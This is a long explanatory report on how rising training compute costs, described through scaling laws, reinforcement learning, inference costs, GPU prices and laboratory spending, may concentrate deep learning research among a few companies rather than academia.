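# Computing Costs and the Concentration of Deep Learning Research

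## The argument and the terms it uses

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind today's chatbots, image generators and machine translation. A deep learning system, or model, is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers through training, which fits the function to a great many examples. Since about 2012 they have made the best models larger and larger, and the cost of training has risen so much that very few organisations can pay for the largest. University researchers in particular worry that the companies able to pay have gained a research advantage, meaning a greater ability to find, test and use new results, which would last longer than the benefit of a better product. Whether they are right depends on several separate claims, and on how well open science, cheaper methods, online education and public computing counteract that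 advantage.

### What training a model involves

The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, and their count is the usual measure of its size. To train a language model, developers first split a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software compares this prediction with the actual next token, calculates how a slight change in each parameter would have changed the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. It then repeats this with the next stretch of text. Leading models have gone through tens of trillions of tokens in runs of more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field. This long first stage is called pre-training. In post-training, developers refine the model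 for particular tasks or behaviour, for instance by rewarding good answers.

All of this comes down to multiplication and addition. One arithmetic operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP, and researchers measure training compute in FLOP ("compute" is the general word for computing work, or for the chips that supply it). OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) sets out how to do the count, with AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, as one of its examples. A single image passing through AlexNet takes about 0.75 billion steps, each a multiplication plus an addition, hence two FLOP. Working backwards to find the parameter changes brings the total to three times the forward pass. The training set held 1.2 million images, and the developers went through it 90 times:

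0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI also estimated the number from the hardware, using two chips that ran for five to six days at an assumed third of their rated speed, and got nearly the same answer. Model size and data both cost money because total computation is the work per example multiplied by the number of examples. Doubling the parameters roughly doubles the work per example, and doubling the number of examples doubles the total again.

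This work is done mostly on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform many operations at once and were first designed for video games. In this report, "GPU" also covers rival AI chips such as Google's TPUs. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure a fleet in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total rated speed.

### How the bill became a research question

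Three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet on two GTX 580s, graphics cards that any gamer could buy, and won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest with it. They expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets to improve their results with no other change. Much of the field came to share that expectation and based its spending on it.

In May 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold in all. It would have grown sevenfold had it followed Moore's law, the roughly two-year doubling for computer chips. Better chips explained part of the rise, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. The trend describes only the top of the field, because OpenAI chose well-known results that had used a lot of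 compute for their time.

In an appendix to the same analysis, however, OpenAI listed important results that had needed very little compute. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, used about fifteen times as much compute as AlexNet, a tiny amount compared with that year's largest runs. The Adam optimiser, a standard procedure for adjusting parameters, took less than AlexNet. OpenAI still concluded that governments should consider more funding for academic AI research, since some kinds of it were becoming expensive.

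Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, examined the logs of an earlier project of Strubell's, a system for analysing the grammar of sentences whose paper had won a best-paper award at a major conference. Training such a model once would have cost between $52 and $175 in rented cloud computing. Developing it took 4,789 training jobs over 172 days, the equivalent of about 60 GPUs running continuously, and would have cost $103,000 to $350,000 in the cloud, nearly all of it for experimentation. They warned that researchers with good ideas but no large-scale compute "will simply not be able to execute their ideas" and would turn to other problems, and they proposed a government-funded computing cloud for academics. Their evidence is about prices, and they did not count researchers who had dropped an idea because they lacked GPUs, so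 the warning was more a reasonable inference than a finding. In 2020 Ahmed and Wahed gave the gap between large companies and other researchers its usual name, the compute divide.

These are early documents, and budgets have grown greatly since. OpenAI estimated that the hardware behind the largest runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026 alone, though that sum also covers serving its users.

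### The argument in five claims

Put as a chain, the argument runs like this:

1. Larger models trained on more data perform better.
2. Scale costs money.
3. Researchers must test new ideas at scale to find out whether they work.
4. Groups that can pay for the tests therefore learn more than groups that cannot.
5. What they learn brings in the money for the next round.

The claim that larger models perform better rests on observation. OpenAI wrote in 2018 only that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance" in many domains. Researchers have since fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the training compute.

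Training costs have risen because developers have increased scale much faster than chips have improved. If scale had grown only as fast as chips improved, costs would have stayed flat. Stanford HAI reports that leading chips do about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (the most capable at the time) has grown about fivefold every year since 2020. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a billion times AlexNet's.

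The argument that computing costs concentrate research, and not just product development, depends on the need to test ideas at scale. If every method that helped a small model also helped a large one, a university group with four GPUs could discover methods and leave the scaling to others, and the price of a frontier model would matter little to science. The argument therefore holds only if small experiments are misleading at least some of the time. Its supporters often cite the fact that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 (everything used to develop models, as opposed to serving users) went to research and experiments, and only a minority to the final training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other labs. This shows that companies run many experiments, but not how many of them had to be large.

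Money is only part of what separates industry from academia, even if good tests are expensive and those who pay for them learn more. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) trace the divide to funding, to large firms' cheap access to their own data centres, and to engineering skill, since doctoral students working alone or in small teams rarely learn to run big clusters of chips. They add that academics often work on questions that never needed much compute. To that extent, the hardware gap reflects a difference in interests, and closing it would do less for science than the raw ratio of industry to academic compute suggests.

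If the last claim is true, the advantage lasts. Otherwise, a company might buy a lead one year and lose it the next to whoever spent more. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, describes a loop in which compute leads to better research and stronger models, these lead to better products and wider use, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". As evidence, Friar notes that from 2023 to 2025 OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power, while its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Critics describe the same mechanism. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on human rights in the European Union, calls it a cumulative advantage.

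Revenue and computing capacity can rise together without showing which drives the other, and a company that wants to raise money has reason to present them as a self-reinforcing cycle. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) names private capital and commercial partnerships as sources of funding alongside revenue, so part of the next round of spending depends on what investors expect customers to pay later. It adds that wide use helps the company learn from customers' behaviour what to work on. The cycle does not require scientific discovery, since a firm could sustain it with good engineering and a large sales force.

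Grants also create a feedback loop among universities. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, describe how well-equipped institutions can offer proposal staff, infrastructure and time free from teaching, which help researchers win awards that pay for more of the same. They cite a survey of American doctoral departments in computing in which research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year, while the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. The term "academia" therefore covers both rich and poor institutions.

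### Where the counter-forces are supposed to act

Open science is an objection to the claim that those who pay for experiments learn more. If a company publishes its papers and code, others learn what its experiments showed without paying for them. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also spare researchers the cost of pre-training. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend sharing such models partly for that reason. Researchers get these benefits only if someone with a large budget chooses to publish.

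Cheaper methods are meant to weaken the link between scale and money. According to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the Transformer surpassed a system from three years earlier at English-to-French translation with 61 times less training compute. Developers can also cut costs through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. But a rich laboratory can use the same methods and spend what it saves on a larger model. Gains in algorithmic efficiency therefore help a group that wants to reach a fixed level of performance much more than one that wants to catch up with the leaders.

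Online education, like open science, affects who learns. It spreads the skills that Besiroglu and colleagues find scarce in universities, but it doesn't provide chips, and its best students may go to work for the companies that have them.

With public computing, a government pays for GPUs so that researchers without customers can run experiments they could not otherwise afford. An agency can also allocate time on the machines by scientific merit, which offers a way around the revenue loop. Allen and Taufer's account of grants is a reason to check whether agencies manage to do this in practice.

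None of the four bears on the claim that larger models perform better. That would fail only if added scale stopped paying off.

### Four things a few groups might hold

"Concentration" in this debate can refer to chips, to frontier models, to knowledge of how to build models and why they work, or to influence on the field, meaning whose questions, tools and standards other researchers take up. People switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph, but evidence that one of these is concentrated is weak evidence that the others are.

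A company can make frontier models without owning many chips. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the giant data-centre owners Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic make frontier models but rent nearly all the hardware they use. Influence can also become more concentrated as knowledge spreads, because a company that gives a model away shares what it knows and may get everyone else to build on its designs.

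The sharpest contrast is between counts of models and counts of papers. Stanford HAI, using a list curated by Epoch AI, counts 95 notable AI models for 2025, of which companies alone produced 87 and universities alone produced one. Yet universities wrote 68.1% of the AI papers of 2024 and companies 11.5%. Among the 100 most-cited papers of each year, the number from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. A reader who saw only the model counts would conclude that companies do nearly all the research, while one who saw only the citation counts might think they were leaving the field.

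Academic institutions publish more AI papers than industrial ones, and this does not seem to be only because most AI papers have nothing to do with frontier models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) looks only at papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, and still finds 4,851 papers from 611 academic institutions against 1,425 from 163 industrial ones.

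The fall in highly cited industry papers is harder to interpret. The 2024 count credits industry with six of the top 100 papers, but Google alone contributed to seven, so the count must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities. Citation tables also cover only published research. A company that stops publishing drops out of them but keeps its knowledge, and a laboratory with a large enough lead has a commercial reason to share less.

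## How scaling laws turn better models into larger computing bills

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, quantified how language models improve with size and training data. They trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, then measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the token that comes next, averaged over many tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 14% has a loss of about 1.97.

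The loss followed a power law. Multiplying the parameters, the data or the compute by a given factor divided the loss by a fixed factor, as long as neither of the other two was limiting performance. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute efficiently cut it by about 11%. The trend in compute held across eight orders of magnitude. Changes to a model's shape, such as making it deeper and narrower, had little effect.

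Kaplan and colleagues also gave a rule of thumb for the amount of computing. As with AlexNet, the full count is three times the forward pass, which for a Transformer takes about two FLOP per parameter for every token. Training compute is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Later research revised their advice on dividing a compute budget between model size and data. Given ten times the compute, they had recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much data. Developers built very large models on roughly constant amounts of text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models and concluded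 that size and data should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with Gopher's compute budget but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). By the rule of thumb, this took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, and it did better in 51 of the subjects.

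Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on the earlier study using the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the parameter adjustments over a run) for runs of every length, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the disagreement to how Kaplan's group counted parameters. The group left the parameters that convert tokens into numbers out of its model sizes. These make up a large share of a small model, and most of the group's models were small.

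### The loss formula

The Chinchilla study summarised its runs in one equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again parameters and tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Only the other two terms can be removed. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, where A sets the penalty's size and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the corresponding penalty for finite data.

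The equation shows why a developer should raise size and data together. Suppose the model grows while the data stay fixed. A/N^α shrinks towards zero, but B/D^β does not move, so more and more compute goes into a penalty that has already become small. The best division of a budget is the point where moving a little compute from one side to the other no longer helps. With C = 6ND, that happens when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. The two penalties must then keep a constant ratio, and they can do so only if N and D both grow:

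- N grows as C to the power β/(α + β)
- D grows as C to the power α/(α + β)
- the removable loss falls as C to the power −αβ/(α + β)

When α and β are close, both powers are near one half. Ten times the compute is then enough to train a model about three times larger on three times the data. A model with ten times the parameters needs about a hundred times the compute, which greatly increases the bill. In the Chinchilla study's projections, a one-billion-parameter model needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and a ten-billion-parameter model needs 1.2 × 10²².

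### What ten times the compute buys

The published exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found more precise values, 0.3392 and 0.2849, in comments in the original paper's source files, but found that these did not fit the data well. Without access to the original runs, they took the PDF of a scatter plot, converted the colour of each dot back into a loss, and refitted the equation to 240 points.

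Their refit gave α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. It also removed an inconsistency. The original constants imply that the best model trains on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla trained on 20, the ratio supported by the study's other two methods. The original error margins were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Chinchilla's developers confirmed that these problems arose because their fitting software had stopped too early.

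| | Original Chinchilla fit | 2024 replication |
|---|---|---|
| α (model size) | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β (data) | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Power of compute in the removable loss | −0.155 | −0.178 |
| Cut in removable loss from 10× compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve it | about 90× | about 50× |
| Compute needed to quarter it | about 8,000× | about 2,400× |

The replication's figures are more trustworthy but still inexact. Halving takes about 40 times the computing if both exponents are one standard error higher, and about 60 times if both are one standard error lower.

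In absolute terms, the gains look small. With the replication's constants, the best model for Chinchilla's budget has a loss of 1.974, of which 1.817 is the floor and 0.157 is removable. Ten times the compute reduces the removable part to 0.104, which lowers the total loss by less than 3% and raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.9% to 14.6%.

The 2020 exponent for compute, 0.05, looks much smaller than the later ones because Kaplan's formulas have no constant E for the floor. They treat the whole loss as reducible, including the part that is not. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that dropping E greatly underestimates the exponents and makes the fit much worse.

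Later work has mostly upheld the recommendation to grow both model size and training data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the reported parameter counts differed from those implied by the reported designs by as much as 15.2%. They repeated the analysis under three interpretations of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. The ratio varies more outside ordinary text. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected a dozen studies covering text, images, audio, DNA, proteins and other data. The best model size grew in proportion to compute raised to a power between 0.36 and 0.78, depending on the study, and data grew with compute in all of them.

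Czech and colleagues also show that a moderate mistake in dividing the budget wastes little compute. A popular shortcut for fitting the law, which Meta used for Llama 3, overestimates the best number of tokens by about 60% at the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, yet following it would waste only 6.5% of the compute. Gopher's division was much further from the best one, and by the replication's constants, a well-divided budget could have matched its performance with about half the compute. Once developers had corrected that mistake, the main way left to improve their models was to spend more, unless they could find a method that got better results from the same compute.

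### Why diminishing returns can raise the capital needed

One might expect a flattening curve to discourage spending. Whether it does depends on what the spender is trying to achieve.

Suppose a developer currently spends 1 unit on computing and has a removable loss of 100. Under the original Chinchilla exponents, spending 10 units reduces that loss to 70, 100 units to 49, and 1,000 units to 34. Each step reduces the loss by the same proportion, but the first costs 9 extra units and the third costs 900. A developer who needs only a fixed level of performance will stop increasing its spending once it reaches that level, and cheaper chips will then reduce the cost of reaching it every year.

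Developers of frontier models rarely have that option, because customers and prospective staff compare them with one another. To keep its removable loss 30% below a rival's, a developer must spend ten times as much as the rival. If the rival moves from 1 unit to 10, the leader must move from 10 to 100, and the gap grows from 9 units to 90. The ratio is unchanged, but a university or a start-up must raise the actual sum, which has grown tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold each year. At that rate, scale alone would halve the removable loss every two and a half to three years, and anyone who kept pace would need more than fifty times as much compute by the end of that period.

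This part of the argument depends on demand as much as on mathematics. A scaling law can be used to estimate the cost of staying ahead, but not whether staying ahead is worth that cost. If buyers stopped caring about the difference between the best model and the next best, the developer that spent least would have the advantage under the same scaling curve, and some people expect small models to converge on large ones for this reason.

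### Where the inference weakens

A scaling law may be less accurate for training runs larger than those it was fitted to. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and saw signs that the best model size deviated from a power law at high compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and found that its forecasts became less accurate as the compute of the predicted runs moved further beyond that of the fitted ones.

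A more troubling problem is that the data often do not determine a single curve. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs, fitted the formula in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. They extrapolated these alternative fits to 300 times the largest training compute in each set. The fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Some of that spread came from poor fitting software, but on synthetic data they found a 75-fold difference even between two fits within 1% of the best possible.

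Marin's *About Delphi*, which describes an openly documented family of models, nevertheless reports a successful forecast over the same distance. Before its largest run, the team registered a prediction based on runs that had used 300 times less compute, and it came within 0.2% of the final loss. Total loss changes so slowly with compute that a 0.2% error in loss could mean a large error in compute, but with the replication's constants it means an error of only about 10%. The team chose its training settings by the same recipe at every size, which probably helped. A careful group can therefore forecast loss well, but a curve taken from someone else's published runs is a much weaker guide to the cost of the next frontier model.

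All these laws also assume plentiful fresh text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the formula to cases where data or model size, rather than compute, is the bottleneck.

The other weakness is that the formula predicts loss, while people want models that perform tasks well. Gopher and Chinchilla differ by a little over 1% in total loss on the replication's constants, but by 7.6 points on MMLU. A small change in loss can therefore matter a great deal, but the formula doesn't show how much scores will change, and the relationship varies from task to task. On Marin's benchmarks, models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOP score close to chance even while the probabilities they give to the right answers improve smoothly. A group limited to that much compute could easily mistake a useful method for a useless one if it looked only at scores. It can avoid this by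 measuring the probabilities, as the Marin team does, and then using other models to estimate how those probabilities translate into correct answers.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Since 2024, developers have put a growing share of compute into reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, software checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The expense comes largely from generating the attempts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an academic study of models with 12 and 14 billion parameters, used 512 problems per step, with 16 attempts at each problem and up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. Each step could therefore generate up to 134 million tokens, and each main run had 200 steps.

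Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new reinforcement learning techniques initially let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI could therefore release GPT-5, a better model than GPT-4.5 that very likely took less compute to train. This is the clearest recent exception to the rule that a better model needs a larger final training run.

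The saving depended on how little compute post-training had used before. Most earlier models had used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so multiplying post-training by ten added less than a tenth to the bill. Another tenfold increase would double the original bill, and one more would make it eleven times as large. Epoch AI expected post-training to keep growing at that rate for little more than a year from September 2025. The research bill could also rise even when the final run was smaller. Epoch AI points out that post-training at larger scale takes a great deal of experimentation, and it cites projections in which OpenAI's spending on R&D compute nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

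The largest published measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study led largely from Meta that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that the pass rate on held-out mathematics problems follows an S-shaped curve. With the symbols renamed to avoid confusion with the loss formula, it is

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

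R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ the pass rate at the start, R_max the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and s the steepness of the curve. If s were 1, the model would need nine times C_mid to make 90% of the possible gain, and eleven times that amount to make 99%.

Reinforcement learning differs from pre-training because each method has a ceiling that no amount of compute can take it past. Raising the ceiling requires a better recipe or a larger model. In one test, computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, identifies model size as the most powerful factor. In the Meta-led experiments, a larger model used a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to match and then pass one with 8 billion parameters. Groups that can afford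 more pre-training therefore also get more from reinforcement learning.

Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that lead at small budgets fall behind at large ones, and they write that reliance on large-scale experiments "sidelines most of the academic community". Their curve is meant as a partial remedy, letting researchers estimate a performance ceiling from the early part of a run. Fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. That is only a twofold extrapolation, while Marin's for pre-training was 300-fold. Even their mid-sized comparisons took up to 16,000 GPU-hours each, which would take a group with four of the same chips more than five months.

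Forecasts are also less reliable away from the training material. Cheng and colleagues compared the S-curve with a simpler law in which each doubling of compute adds a constant number of points. Over the first 200 steps the two were often almost indistinguishable, so the early runs did not show which would fit better later. At nearly twice the compute, a model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the constant-gain law, while one trained on mathematics and coding flattened out. Predictions held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning.

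### Longer reasoning at the time of use

Developers can also use more compute when a model answers a question, by letting it reason at length or attempt the question several times. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) evaluated 19 open models and found that accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute per question, then levels off. Until it levels off, each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by roughly the same factor. Accuracy levelled off below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question on easier mathematics tests and at considerably higher compute on harder ones.

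Past some point, more reasoning can make a model less accurate. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two open-weight models with 32 billion parameters between 500 and 16,000 tokens for each of 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The models started at 28% and 25% accuracy. Each additional 500 tokens helped less than the previous 500, and accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens, then fell. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, so this result is weak evidence of where a frontier model would peak.

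*InfoOrgBench* (2026) found a similar limit in a more recent system on a different task, in which AI agents organise scattered information into a hierarchy. A higher reasoning setting for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens and lowered the score by 1.0 point, which is within the margin of error. Combining three runs tripled the number of tokens and changed the score by at most half a point. Using the correct answer to pick the best of the three would have added 4.5 points, so the extra runs did contain better work that the combining methods failed to use. Longer reasoning helps most where the model or some software can tell a good answer from a bad one.

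Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models to compare the two newer uses of computing power, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at the time of use. Matching the gain from 100 times more compute at the time of use typically took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord concludes that further progress of this kind will come mostly from longer reasoning, which someone must pay for again with every question. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast. Both can be right, since a fixed task may get cheaper every year while the hardest tasks models can manage stay expensive.

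If Ord is right, part of the cost moves from a single huge training run to many small payments. A university team that could never train the model can still afford long reasoning on a few hundred problems. Serving millions of users this way is far more expensive, and that expense affects how models are trained. Using a model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, against six for training, so once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, use has taken as much computation as training.

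A developer who expects heavy use therefore has a reason to train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, that ratio minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) considers models that answer each question several times, which strengthens the reason for long training. Researchers who download such a model can run it more cheaply, while its developer has paid for the extra training.

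## What frontier research costs and who has the chips

A scaling law gives the size of a training run in FLOP. Converting FLOP to dollars requires three more numbers: the chip's rated speed, the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice (its utilisation), and its hourly price.

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × hourly price

Peak speed is in FLOP per second and an hour has 3,600 seconds, so the part in brackets is the useful work one GPU does in an hour. Utilisation stays well below 100% because a chip often has to wait for data from its memory or from other chips.

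Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, on rented H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for numbers stored in 8 bits. Developers have mostly trained with more precise 16-bit numbers, which the chip handles about half as fast. At 35% utilisation, the run takes

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 400 million GPU-hours

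At $2 an hour, renting the chips for xAI's run would have cost about $0.8 billion. This is an estimate of what a renter would have paid, since xAI owned most of its chips. The cost would rise to $1.1 billion if utilisation fell to 25%. Training in 8 bits at the original utilisation would halve the $0.8 billion.

Harvard's Kempner Institute has one of the largest academic clusters in the United States, with 1,144 Nvidia GPUs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). If all of them were H100s working only on this run, they would need 40 years to finish it. Only 808 are H100s or H200s (the two have the same rated speed), and those alone would take about 57 years.

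### The price of an hour

The hourly price of an H100 or its equivalent varies more than fourfold with the buyer and the contract. Epoch AI reports that a one-year rental of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 through 2024. By August 2025, a three-year contract cost about $1.30 an hour. Google DeepMind probably pays less than $1 per H100-equivalent hour, because Google designs its own TPUs and DeepMind doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin.

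At the other extreme, SpaceX, which has bought xAI, agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month. Epoch AI presumes that these are Blackwell chips, Nvidia's successor to the H100, with the combined computing power of around 280,000 H100s. If so, the price is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour. Across this range of prices, the example run would cost from under $0.4 billion to $1.8 billion.

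Buyers who can commit for years get lower prices. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than the same compute under multi-year ones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, takes these figures from the company's filing for a stock-market listing. In the filing, Anthropic attributes its operating loss that quarter, after an operating profit the quarter before, to the short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

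Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. OpenAI's compute target rose by $256 billion between February and July to a similar total, $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. A university that pays for computing out of three-year grants cannot commit to spending on that scale. When it rents, it is likely to pay more per FLOP as well as buy fewer FLOPs.

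### How fast the cost of a training run has grown

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. This cost is amortised, so each run is charged only for the part of the hardware's working life it uses. At that rate, the cost rises about 1,100-fold over eight years. The 90% range for the yearly rate, 2.0 to 2.9, gives an eight-year increase of about 250-fold to 5,000-fold.

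For models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, AI chips and staff were the two largest expenses, at tens of millions of dollars each. Other server parts made up 15–22% of the total, the links between machines 9–13%, and energy only 2–6%, so cheap electricity would have saved little. A university given the chips for free would still have had to pay tens of millions of dollars for staff, which fits the view of Besiroglu and colleagues that engineering skill is part of the compute divide.

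In 2024 Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The example above, based on a model released in 2025, already comes close, though its rental price includes the hardware owner's profit, which the projection's amortised cost leaves out.

Training compute has grown faster than cost. It has grown four to five times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which warns that data on closed models are thin after early 2025. Cheaper chips explain part of the difference, since the computing power a dollar buys has historically risen by about 30% a year. That is too little to explain the whole gap between 2.4-fold yearly growth in cost and four- to fivefold growth in compute. The rest of the gap is poor evidence of any further saving, because the two trends cover different periods and different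 sets of models.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

A company's yearly compute budget covers experiments and serving users as well as final training runs. The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from press reports that Epoch AI uses in its estimates.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | no comparable figure | $0.4 billion |
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
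| 2026 | about $50 billion planned for the year | $3.3 billion in the first quarter, $5.6 billion in the second, nearly $10 billion in the third |

Anthropic's 2026 figures are firmer because the company had to publish its accounts to sell shares. The second-quarter figure comes from Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Subtracting it from the half-year total of $8.945 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the first-quarter figure. The 2023 and third-quarter figures come from Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $19 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than OpenAI spent in all of 2025.

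OpenAI's 2026 figure, which averages $12.5 billion a quarter, is a plan that its president, Greg Brockman, gave in court testimony. The two companies also account for cloud sales differently. When a cloud company sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the computing and counts all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the computing Microsoft used to sell its models, and counted only a fifth of the revenue. Epoch AI thinks the choice of accounting method could change its estimates of the companies' compute by 10–25%, which is too little to alter the trend.

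OpenAI spent some $8 billion on compute for R&D in 2025, about half of its total compute spending. At $2 an hour, that $8 billion would have paid for ten runs like the one in the example. More than half of Anthropic's spending that year went to research and training.

Much of the money for new data centres comes from lenders. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion before it opens and $0.9 billion a year to operate. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the programme, much of it arranged before the company's revenue surged in 2026. Lenders were willing to finance the chips based on sales Anthropic had not yet made, but a university laboratory has no future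 sales to borrow against.

### Owning chips and using them

Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. When a laboratory rents chips from a cloud company, *AI Chip Owners* counts them as the cloud company's. The chips OpenAI uses therefore appear mostly under Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and those Anthropic uses appear mostly under Amazon and Google. The count leaves out chips smuggled into China.

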